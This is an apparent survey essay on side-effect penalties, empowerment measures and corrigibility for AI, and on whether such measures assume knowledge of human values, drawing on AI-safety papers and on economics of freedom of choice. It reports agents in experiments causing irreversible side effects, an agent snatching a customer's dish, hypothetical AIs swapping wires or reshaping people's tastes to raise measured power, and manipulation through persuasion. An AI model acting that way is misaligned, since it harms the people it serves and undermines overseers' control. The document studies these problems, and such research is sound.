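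The aim was a measure that distinguishes between breaking one vase and breaking a hundred. An AI that only tries to keep its starting state reachable can't make this distinction, because breaking the first vase already makes that state unreachable.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave the goals a clearer meaning by treating them as possible future tasks. They assume that after its current task, the AI will be given another, which is to reach a particular state, with every state equally likely. The AI earns an extra reward for leaving itself able to do the next task.

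In one test world, the agent collects two coins and can reach them faster by pushing two boxes into positions from which it can't retrieve them. An agent with no extra reward did this to both boxes, and so did an agent whose only possible future task was to restore the starting state. Collecting a coin already makes that task impossible, so the second agent had no reason to keep the boxes retrievable. An agent with every state as a possible future task kept both boxes retrievable. This is a genuine comparison of goal sets, and the larger set clearly did better.

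The larger set also caused a new problem. In a sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because some future tasks needed the dish. Changing the weights would hardly help. Suppose there are only two possible tasks, one that needs the dish full and one that needs it empty. With a discount rate of 0.99, the agent lets the customer eat only if the second task is at least a hundred times as likely as the first.

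Krakovna and colleagues solved this by rewarding the AI only for tasks that would also have been achievable if it had done nothing. Their agent then left the sushi alone and still avoided the other side effects.

The exact method ran out of memory in a world with three boxes and three coins. When a neural network estimated the AI's prospects for all the tasks at once, the AI caused about one side effect per round there, compared with three without the extra reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning the distribution over tasks from human feedback, but they weighted the tasks equally in all their experiments.

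*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) similarly describes the problem as a game in which the human tells the AI the real objective only after it has started acting. Until then, the AI maximizes its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. On this view, the weights on those objectives are predictions of what people will ask for, and equal weights are right only if people are equally likely to ask for each objective.

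### One random goal in SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built SafeLife, a game with far larger worlds, to test methods of avoiding side effects. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to such environments with a single auxiliary goal.

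SafeLife takes place on a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns. Disturbing these is a side effect, but it does not affect the agent's reward.

Learning a random score for each of the game's billions of states would have taken far too much experience, so Turner and colleagues instead had the agent wander at random and record 100,000 views of the game. They trained a neural network to compress each view into a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. The table compares the resulting agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

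| Task | Points | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | somewhat more | 28% as many |
| Build patterns among more green cells | fewer | 63% as many |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% as many | 39% as many |
| Remove red patterns | about the same | about 75% as many |

This is a strong result for a goal that nobody chose for its content, particularly in the two tasks where the agent caused fewer side effects and earned more points. The penalty worked least well in the task of removing patterns. A crude penalty for every changed cell did better there and also led to fewer side effects in the task with more green cells, though the agent earned fewer points in both tasks. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty usually earned no points.

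The auxiliary goal was less random than the ones in the small worlds. The compressed number reflects how views of the game differ, so it contains information about the environment, but none about what people want. Turner and colleagues also tried a more arbitrary goal, a random weighted sum of a blurred view of the game. This goal reduced side effects by 48% when new cells appeared at random, but only slightly in the other tasks.

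Adding auxiliary goals made the agents perform worse. Agents with four or eight did poorly, whereas in the small worlds more goals had meant fewer side effects. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who did not explain it. Part of the reason may be that the agent has to learn how well it could do on each goal, and a poor estimate turns the penalty into noise. They did find that goals based on more detailed summaries of the game were harder to learn.

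*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) kept the form of the penalty but replaced random goals with scores from overseers that look for particular problems. This method reduced harmful actions in text games and coding tasks.

### Other people's goals

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, address the difference between the AI's abilities and other people's directly. Their AI has a probability distribution over value functions, each of which says how well somebody else would do from a given state. When the AI finishes its task, it receives

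**α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the average of the others' values over the distribution**

A discount applies to the second term. The others may have different abilities from the AI and needn't act perfectly, so these value functions play the same role as a goal-conditioned human policy.

In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a workshop with only one key. The first agent learned its behaviour, and the second followed fixed rules. With α₁ set to 1, the results depended on α₂ as follows:

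| α₂ | First agent's score | Second agent's score | What the first agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Left with the key |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returned the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Let the other agent go first |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. An agent that preserved only its own abilities would have no such reason to return the key, since it could keep using the key itself.

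Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also compared different ways of combining people's interests. An agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the others. If it maximizes the average value, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it maximizes the value for the worst-off agent, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. If it counts only losses relative to the start, it leaves the doll in its original place, because moving it would make one agent worse off. The agent has the same information about the others in all three cases, so the rule for combining goals can matter as much as the weights.

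In the workshop, the second agent always wanted a box, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the AI is unsure what others want or has the wrong weights. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they haven't addressed how to obtain a realistic distribution, though they mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources. They also note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. In another of their examples, one agent loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden. When the AI gives that agent a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces a third agent to take a longer route.

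### The penalty inside a corrigible agent

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which ranks safety rewards ahead of the task, uses a version of the penalty for one of them. The agent's first priority is to wait for human approval. Its second is to keep the off-switch working, its third is to tell the truth, its fourth is to have little impact, and the task comes last. The fourth reward is

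**−(average over auxiliary goals of |expected score after inaction − expected score after the action|).**

The agent may not know exactly what state the world is in, so it uses expected scores. Each auxiliary goal here scores the next state directly, rather than by how well the agent could pursue the goal from there. Nayebi suggests two goals. The first is the highest probability with which people or anything else in the environment could shut the agent down within a set number of steps. The second is 1 if the agent's own values are unchanged and 0 otherwise. Neither is random, and the first describes something people can do to the agent, which is closer to the principal's ability than anything in the original formula.

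According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, its proofs hold for any diverse set of auxiliary goals. They show that the best policy in a one-step game waits for approval and brings the impact penalty to zero. For longer games, they put an upper bound on the probability that an imperfectly trained agent will act without approval, lie or incur an impact penalty.

A penalty of zero means only that the scores for the goals on the list haven't changed. If both goals concern the agent itself, the agent can flatten a garden without penalty once somebody has approved the plan. The guarantee holds for any list, but how much it protects depends on which goals the designers choose.

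A very long list of auxiliary goals causes the opposite problem, as it does for non-obstruction. If one of them is to keep the town's vacant plot empty, the agent would propose nothing rather than the library people want, because it puts low impact ahead of the task.

The number of auxiliary goals also affects how the five rewards must be weighted. If task scores lie between −1 and 1, the ratio of the weight on low impact to the weight on the task must exceed 2/c, where c is the smallest impact the guarantee must rule out. With ten auxiliary goals, completely spoiling one changes the average by 0.1, so the ratio must exceed 20. With a thousand, the change is 0.001 and the ratio must exceed 2,000. Nayebi suggests rounding small impacts up to a fixed step to keep the ratio manageable, and says the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

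### Why small worlds favour random goals

The crate world has only a few dozen states, which differ mainly in where the robot and the crate are. Random scores for these states almost always depend on the crate's position, so the robot detects when it can no longer move the crate. Real rooms contain many more things that can change, and people don't care about most of them.

Suppose a room contains a vase and 19 patterns in the dust on a shelf. A robot can spoil any of these 20 things but can't restore them. Each is either intact or spoiled, so there are 2²⁰ possible states, all of which the robot can reach at the start. It must choose between a route that breaks the vase and one that disturbs three of the dust patterns. Breaking the vase leaves half the states reachable, while disturbing the dust leaves an eighth. Ignoring distance, the relative reachability penalty is 0.5 for the vase and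 0.875 for the dust, so the robot breaks the vase.

Independent random scores give the same ranking. As in the town example, the best of n options has an expected score of n/(n + 1). Breaking the vase lowers this by about one millionth, and disturbing the dust by about seven millionths. A room with the vase and only one dust pattern has four states, and breaking the vase there would lower the expected score from 0.8 to 0.67. So the penalty for breaking the vase almost disappears as irrelevant details accumulate. Designers could raise λ to compensate, but the robot would still rather break the vase than disturb the dust.

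A short list of informed goals avoids this. If the only auxiliary goal is to keep the vase intact, the robot takes the dusty route, however many patterns there are. The compressed number in SafeLife may have helped for a similar reason, since a single number can't capture most of the small differences between states.

Random goals work better for detecting damage that affects almost everything. If the robot burns the house down, it loses the vase, the dust and nearly every other option, so the loss shows up under most random goals. A principal's loss of control over an AI could show up in the same way, because it makes so many other goals harder to achieve.

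These experiments hardly tested choices like the one between a garden and a workshop, which is more like choosing between the vase and the dust. In the crate world and most of the others, the agent could avoid the damage by taking a longer route or doing nothing, so it didn't have to decide which of two things people would miss more. The robot in Heitzig and Potham's test didn't have to decide this either.

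## Whether any choice avoids assuming knowledge of human values

The robot that broke a vase to spare three patterns in the dust had no beliefs, true or false, about what people want. It went wrong because nobody had told it that dust doesn't matter. "Knowledge of human values" can therefore mean several things, which we need to separate before asking whether a measure of corrigibility can do without it.

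Suppose a robot is packing a suitcase for a man who has told it only that he leaves in the morning. It could know his actual values, such as wanting to look respectable at his brother's funeral, where he is going. It could know the range of values a person might have, which includes wanting warm clothes or something to read but hardly includes wanting only left shoes. It could know that people care about some differences between outcomes, such as a black tie instead of a red one at a funeral, and not about others, such as one black sock instead of another. Finally, it could know how people act on a given goal. If this man wants to read on the train, he will look for a book in the outside pocket and miss one packed under his shirts.

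People who say that a measure needs no knowledge of human values usually mean only that it needs no knowledge of the principal's actual values. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI still needs an understanding of cause and effect and a model of how people behave given a goal.

### What each measure needs

| Measure | Actual values | Range of possible values | Differences that matter | How people act on a goal |
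|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | no | only if people write the list | yes | yes |
| Simplicity weights | roughly, to avoid changing them | no | yes | yes |
| Learned weights | yes, as estimates | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-obstruction | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Channel capacity | no | no | yes | no |

A "yes" means that the measure gives sensible results only if somebody, or some training process, supplies that knowledge.

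Equal weighting can avoid judging the range of values by treating every state of the world as a goal, but the weights then depend on which states the model distinguishes. Simplicity weights depend on which features have short names in the description language. Learning the weights requires all four kinds of knowledge, since an AI can't learn a goal that its prior leaves out or that depends on features it doesn't represent. Non-obstruction requires designers to remove unsuitable goals from the set, and Carey and Everitt's version for shutdown also refers to the human's actual values through vigilance.

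Channel capacity requires the least knowledge of human values, but in one example, a robot using this measure gave a woman seven useless switches and blocked everything she wanted.

The main argument that no measure in the table avoids assuming knowledge of human values is that they all depend on a choice of which differences matter. Any comparison of what a person can achieve has to treat some outcomes as the same and others as different. For example, every arrangement of dust on a shelf is physically distinct, but people treat nearly all of them as the same. Designers who adopt people's distinctions are using knowledge of human values. If they adopt other distinctions, the AI will protect what people care about only when those distinctions happen to match people's own.

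A world model trained on human language might learn the right distinctions without anyone writing them down, because people have separate words for gardens and libraries but none for individual patterns of dust. But the model would still contain knowledge of what matters to people, and its usefulness here would depend on that knowledge being right.

### Behaviour does not separate goals from mistakes

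Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an AI can't learn how people act on a goal just by watching them. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's skills, biases and lapses of memory. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

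Any behaviour fits any goal, given a suitable planner (a way of turning goals into actions). Suppose a man eats a whole packet of biscuits every evening. He may want biscuits and be good at getting them, or he may want to lose weight and have no willpower. More observation doesn't settle which, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that all the explanations still fit even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An AI that can't rule out any goal also can't guard against a bad result by acting cautiously. If the worst it could do is leave someone 100 points short of the best possible result, then anything it does leaves that person at least 50 points short under some goal.

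Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, which is a problem for the usual remedy of preferring simple ones. One is that the man wants nothing and would behave the same way whatever he wanted. Another is that he always takes the next action with the highest reward, which is 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else. Both consist of a description of his behaviour plus a few lines of code. No complete explanation can be much shorter, because it must also reproduce his behaviour.

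Reversing the signs causes another problem. It turns any sensible pair (p, R) into one of nearly the same length, in which the man wants the exact opposite and is exactly as bad at getting it as he was good at getting what he wanted in the original pair.

If a sensible explanation is 50 bits longer than an absurd one, simplicity weighting gives the absurd one about a quadrillion times as much weight. Evidence never changes this ratio, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

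The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. They base this on how detailed human biases are and on the lack of a simple theory of them. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which they couldn't have learned from observation alone. Looking inside a person's head might also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better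 hand. The two algorithms look different inside, but an observer could tell which is which only by knowing what their internal variables stand for.

This problem also affects measures that ignore actual goals, because most of them use a goal-conditioned human policy. Suppose the residents of a town can press one button for a garden and another for a workshop, and both buttons work. If the AI assumes that people press the button for what they want, each goal is attainable, and Heitzig and Potham's formula gives a resident log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If the AI assumes that people always press the wrong button, neither goal is attainable, and the AI can raise everyone's power to 1 bit by swapping the wires. If residents were in fact pressing the button for what they wanted, each of them now gets the other project. Their behaviour before the swap fits both assumptions equally well.

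In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham sketch a model in which people sometimes act from habit and otherwise choose imperfectly, guided by what they expect others to do. They say the only significantly "semantically loaded" parts of the world model are the habits, how often people follow them, and these expectations about others. The button example suggests a further assumption about whether people's choices tend to serve their goals or work against them.

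### Telling advice from manipulation

An AI with a correct model of how people act still has to know which ways of influencing them are acceptable. Turner credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the strongest form of non-manipulation requires knowledge of human values. Armstrong made the argument in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), using the example of a valet who works for an ageing billionaire.

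Suppose a billionaire is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could decide who inherits by putting certain pictures on top. Showing him a fair cross-section seems better. It is less clear what the valet should do if the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. It is also unclear what to do if the billionaire wants to leave his money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good, because almost any lesson will shape what he values afterwards.

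Banning lies and threats doesn't solve this, because a sufficiently persuasive AI could talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. Armstrong concludes that we have to judge the AI by comparing where the person ends up with where they should have ended up, and that this requires knowing the person's true values. A range of acceptable results might be enough. The AI might also know that the person should value whatever is in a certain safe without knowing what the safe contains. But Armstrong thinks the AI would still have done nearly all the work of establishing human values, so corrigibility would add little.

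Paul Christiano, whose account of corrigibility Armstrong was criticising, replied that what matters is what the AI is trying to do. If Christiano's AI said that it was trying to get him to believe something, he would tell it to stop. To hide such an aim, the AI would have to tell increasingly elaborate lies, which tests could expose. Another commenter, Wei Dai, imagined an honest AI that explains things clearly but has a slightly lopsided understanding of moral philosophy. It could answer every question truthfully and still convince its user of something wrong. Christiano accepted that this could happen but considered it a separate and less urgent problem.

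Turner's response was that some AI designs may have little incentive to manipulate people even if they can't recognise manipulation. Equal weights and fixed weights reduce this incentive, since the AI gains nothing merely from changing what people want. But an AI without the incentive must still make choices that can influence people, just as a valet must put one of the albums on top even if he has no stake in his employer's will.

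Attempts to define manipulation precisely have run into the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides a person's goal when it puts them in a situation where they act badly by the standard of that goal. Applying this definition requires knowing the goal. The definition also has no natural baseline, so an AI that fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding them too. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews several other approaches and finds that none separates good advice from manipulation. Penalizing large effects doesn't help, for instance, because good advice can change a life as much as bad advice can. An AI indifferent to what people end up believing would avoid steering them, but it would also explain difficult things poorly.

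### Who has to have the knowledge

The similarity factor in Max Harms's formula compares the principal's likely goals with those she would have had if the AI had done nothing. This comparison raised the question of whether the formula assumes knowledge of human values. Under the post that introduced the formula, a reader objected that corrigibility was supposed to spare people from having to understand human values. The reader asked how, without that understanding, we would stop our own AI or other AIs from manipulating those values.

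Harms agreed that the machine would have to develop at least a rough understanding of human values to avoid disrupting them. But the designers wouldn't need such an understanding beforehand, which Harms considered the important advantage.

This is a real advantage, partly because a mistaken estimate of Alice's goals affects only the similarity factor in Harms's formula. The fixed distribution Q determines how well the AI prepares for different orders. An AI that wrongly believes she loves pizza therefore still has a reason to bring the cake she orders, whereas an assistance-game robot with the same belief might bring pizza.

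Harms also suggested making the estimate easier by comparing Alice's present goals with those she would have if the AI froze for a minute, rather than those she would have if it had never acted. The AI could then build her a fortress against propaganda if she asked for one, even if the fortress affected what she wanted years later.

But the designers can't leave everything to the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't learn Alice's goals from her behaviour without normative assumptions, so somebody has to build those in or choose training data that conveys them. The designers also have to decide which changes in her goals are serious. Harms's example of a similarity factor is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the AI lowers the chance that Alice prefers pizza to cake from 90% to 80%, the factor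 is about 0.96. It is also about 0.96 if the AI lowers the chance that she wants to be kind rather than cruel to her sister from 90% to 80%.

Harms would rather train an AI on examples of corrigible behaviour than on a formula. The same reader asked how anyone could collect examples of non-manipulation without knowing what manipulation is. Harms proposed starting with uncontroversial cases in a narrow set of familiar tasks and training the AI to be passive everywhere else. This requires much less than a theory of human values, but the designers would still need to recognise the uncontroversial cases before training.

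### Ranking menus by counting

Economists and philosophers have had a similar dispute about how much freedom of choice a person gets from an opportunity set, a menu of options from which the person can take exactly one. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) surveys the answers. If someone prefers tea to coffee and only the final choice matters, a menu with both is worth no more than tea alone. The menu with both is worth more if freedom is valuable in itself, or if she might change her mind.

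*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposes three axioms. All menus with a single option give equal freedom, because none of them offers a choice. Two options give more freedom than one of them alone. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which gives more freedom.

Together, these axioms imply that menus must be ranked by the number of options they contain. A menu with only a tie gives as much freedom as one with only a raincoat, and adding a book to both preserves the equality, so {tie, book} gives as much freedom as {raincoat, book}. Similarly, {book} gives as much freedom as {hat}, so adding a raincoat to both shows that {book, raincoat} gives as much as {hat, raincoat}. Therefore {tie, book} gives as much freedom as {hat, raincoat}. Repeating such steps shows that all menus of the same size give equal freedom and that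 longer menus always give more. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle".

The axiom about adding options rests on an implicit assumption about which differences matter. If {black tie} and {raincoat} count as equal, the axiom implies that adding a second, identical black tie to both keeps them equal. Two identical ties would then count the same as a tie and a raincoat, which nobody who knows what ties are for would accept.

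Amartya Sen argued that we can't judge the extent of a person's freedom without considering what she values, because three options she considers awful don't give her as much freedom as three she considers excellent. Heitzig and Potham cite Sen's work on people's capabilities as an inspiration for their measure, although the measure's neutrality axiom treats every goal alike.

If we measured freedom using only a person's actual preferences, a government could increase prisoners' measured freedom by teaching them to like their cells. Similarly, if Q followed Alice's real goals, an AI could raise her measured power by changing her tastes.

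### Preferences a reasonable person might have

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested a compromise in 1982, under which an option adds to someone's freedom if a reasonable person in their position might choose it, even if they never would themselves. Pattanaik and Xu later similarly counted only options that some reasonable preference ranks first among those available. In the suitcase example, this excludes the eleven left shoes but includes a swimming costume, even though the man is going to a funeral.

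This approach requires knowing the range of possible values instead of the actual values, and somebody has to decide who is reasonable. The counting rule can also give a lower count when a better option is added. Suppose a menu has three ordinary meals, each of which is some reasonable person's favourite. If the cook adds a superb meal that everyone ranks first, the number of options that count falls from three to one. Adding up each possible person's best score avoids this, because a new option never lowers any of those scores.

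David Kreps arrived at such a sum in 1979 by studying preferences for flexibility. He considered people who choose a menu now and an option from it later, without knowing what they will want by then. Under fairly weak conditions, their ranking of menus has the form

**value of menu A = sum, over possible future preferences s, of the highest score that s gives to any option in A.**

This is power as an average, with the weights included in the scores. Kreps's theorem also works in the other direction. Barberà and colleagues explain that economists have used it to recover a list of preferences from a ranking of menus that was defined without them. Adding an option must never lower a menu's rank, and if an option improves a large menu, it must also improve any smaller menu contained in it. Under these conditions, there is a list of preferences such that adding an option makes no difference exactly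 when the menu already contains something at least as good according to every preference on the list.

Counting meets both conditions, so it implies a list of preferences. Under counting, an extra option always improves a menu, even one that already contains everything else. The list must therefore include, for every option, somebody who ranks it strictly first, however worthless it seems. If there is one such person per option, who gives that option 1 and all others 0, Kreps's sum equals the number of options on the menu. So anyone who ranks menus by counting ranks them as though every option were somebody's favourite and all these people mattered equally.

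However, more than one list of preferences can fit the same ranking of menus. The ranking doesn't determine the weights either, because doubling a preference's scores and halving its weight leaves the sum unchanged. So a designer can't tell whose interests a measure protects just from how it ranks menus.

### Traffic lights and religion

Charles Taylor gave the best-known argument against measuring freedom by counting restricted acts in 1979. He compared London with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. A Londoner who meets eight red lights on each of 250 working days has to stop 2,000 times a year. An Albanian who would have gone to a weekly service misses 52 services a year. By this count, Albania looks freer, which Taylor considered absurd. He concluded that we can't compare freedoms without a background view of which activities are significant in human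 life.

Defenders of counting can reply that we should count combinations of acts instead, because a ban on religion rules out every plan that includes religious teaching, publishing or meeting, while a red light only delays a journey. If a believer can choose whether to do each of five religious acts in a week, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the ban leaves one. A light that prevents a driver from crossing one junction without stopping leaves half of the driver's combinations, so this method makes the ban far worse without any judgement about significance. But the result still depends on how we divide up acts. If we list each junction separately, lights that stop the driver at six of them leave only one combination in 64, which makes them worse than the ban.

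In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview by Costella (2021), Ian Carter, who wrote *A Measure of Freedom*, says that liberals generally treat freedom as an independent standard, not as something defined by utility, wellbeing or property rights. If more freedom only meant a greater ability to get valuable things, we could drop the word and talk about those things instead. Carter adds that measuring freedom as an independent standard led him to the problem of how to individuate acts.

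Counting options also has practical advantages. Nobody can make you freer by changing your tastes, no official decides whose preferences are reasonable, and people with unusual interests count as much as everyone else. People also discover what they want partly by having options they didn't ask for.

The economist Efe Ok proved that a plausible definition of transfers that make people's opportunities more equal works only if menus are ranked by the number of options they contain. Barberà and colleagues consider this discouraging for anyone who wants to measure inequality of opportunity, because counting is such a restrictive way to rank menus.

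Anyone who counts options still has to decide what to count. Barberà and colleagues describe three rules studied by Martin van Hees, who separates what is technically possible for a person from what other people permit. Suppose a person has ten possible options and nobody blocks any of them. An AI then raises the number of possible options to 30 but blocks 12 of them. The person is freer if we count permitted options, which rise from 10 to 18. The person is less free if we count blocked options, which rise from 0 to 12, or if we use the share of possible options that are permitted, which falls from 100% to 60%.

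Kaushik Basu pointed out that counting someone's options also requires predicting what others will do. If two choirs want the same hall on Thursday, each has the option of using it only if the other doesn't book it.

Carter's defence is strongest when somebody uses the count to describe a society, because nobody is inventing new junctions to raise the count. An AI that maximises the count has a reason to invent them.

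### Needing less knowledge

A more modest claim, which could well be true, is that measuring power over many goals takes less knowledge of human values than pursuing one person's goal directly. With 20 possible outcomes, specifying one person's complete ranking takes about 61 bits, because there are 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. Sorting the outcomes into groups, where nobody cares about the differences within a group, takes about 46 bits. The saving is small for one person, but if everyone agrees on the groups, one sorting serves a thousand people, who might otherwise need a thousand rankings.

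Supporters of the claim would therefore have to show that people agree more about which differences matter than about what is best. That seems likely for dust and door colours, but less likely for nettles, which most people would clear but one neighbour grows for butterflies.

They would also have to show how wrong the designers can be before the AI makes bad choices. In the town that can keep only one building, suppose people succeed at their goals 40% of the time in the music building and always at the sports ground. If all entries have equal weight and the list has one for sport and six for music, the AI keeps the sports ground, because 6 × 0.4² = 0.96 is less than 1. With a seventh entry for music, it keeps the music building instead. If both buildings were equally reliable, one more entry for music than for sport would be enough.

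Some of the knowledge needed about behaviour may be very slight. In the example with two buttons, suppose people press the right one with probability q. Heitzig and Potham's sum is 2q² with the wires as they are and 2(1 − q)² with the wires crossed. The AI therefore leaves the wires alone whenever it believes that q is above one half, even if its estimate is otherwise inaccurate. Turner similarly expects that empowering people will tend to be good unless they are more anti-rational than rational.

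An experiment could compare the two approaches when both have poor information. Researchers could put a robot in a room where it has to damage either the vase or the dust, and give it a flawed list of which differences matter. A second robot would learn its owner's goal from equally flawed evidence. If the modest claim is right, the first robot will keep the vase safe for longer than the second as the errors grow.
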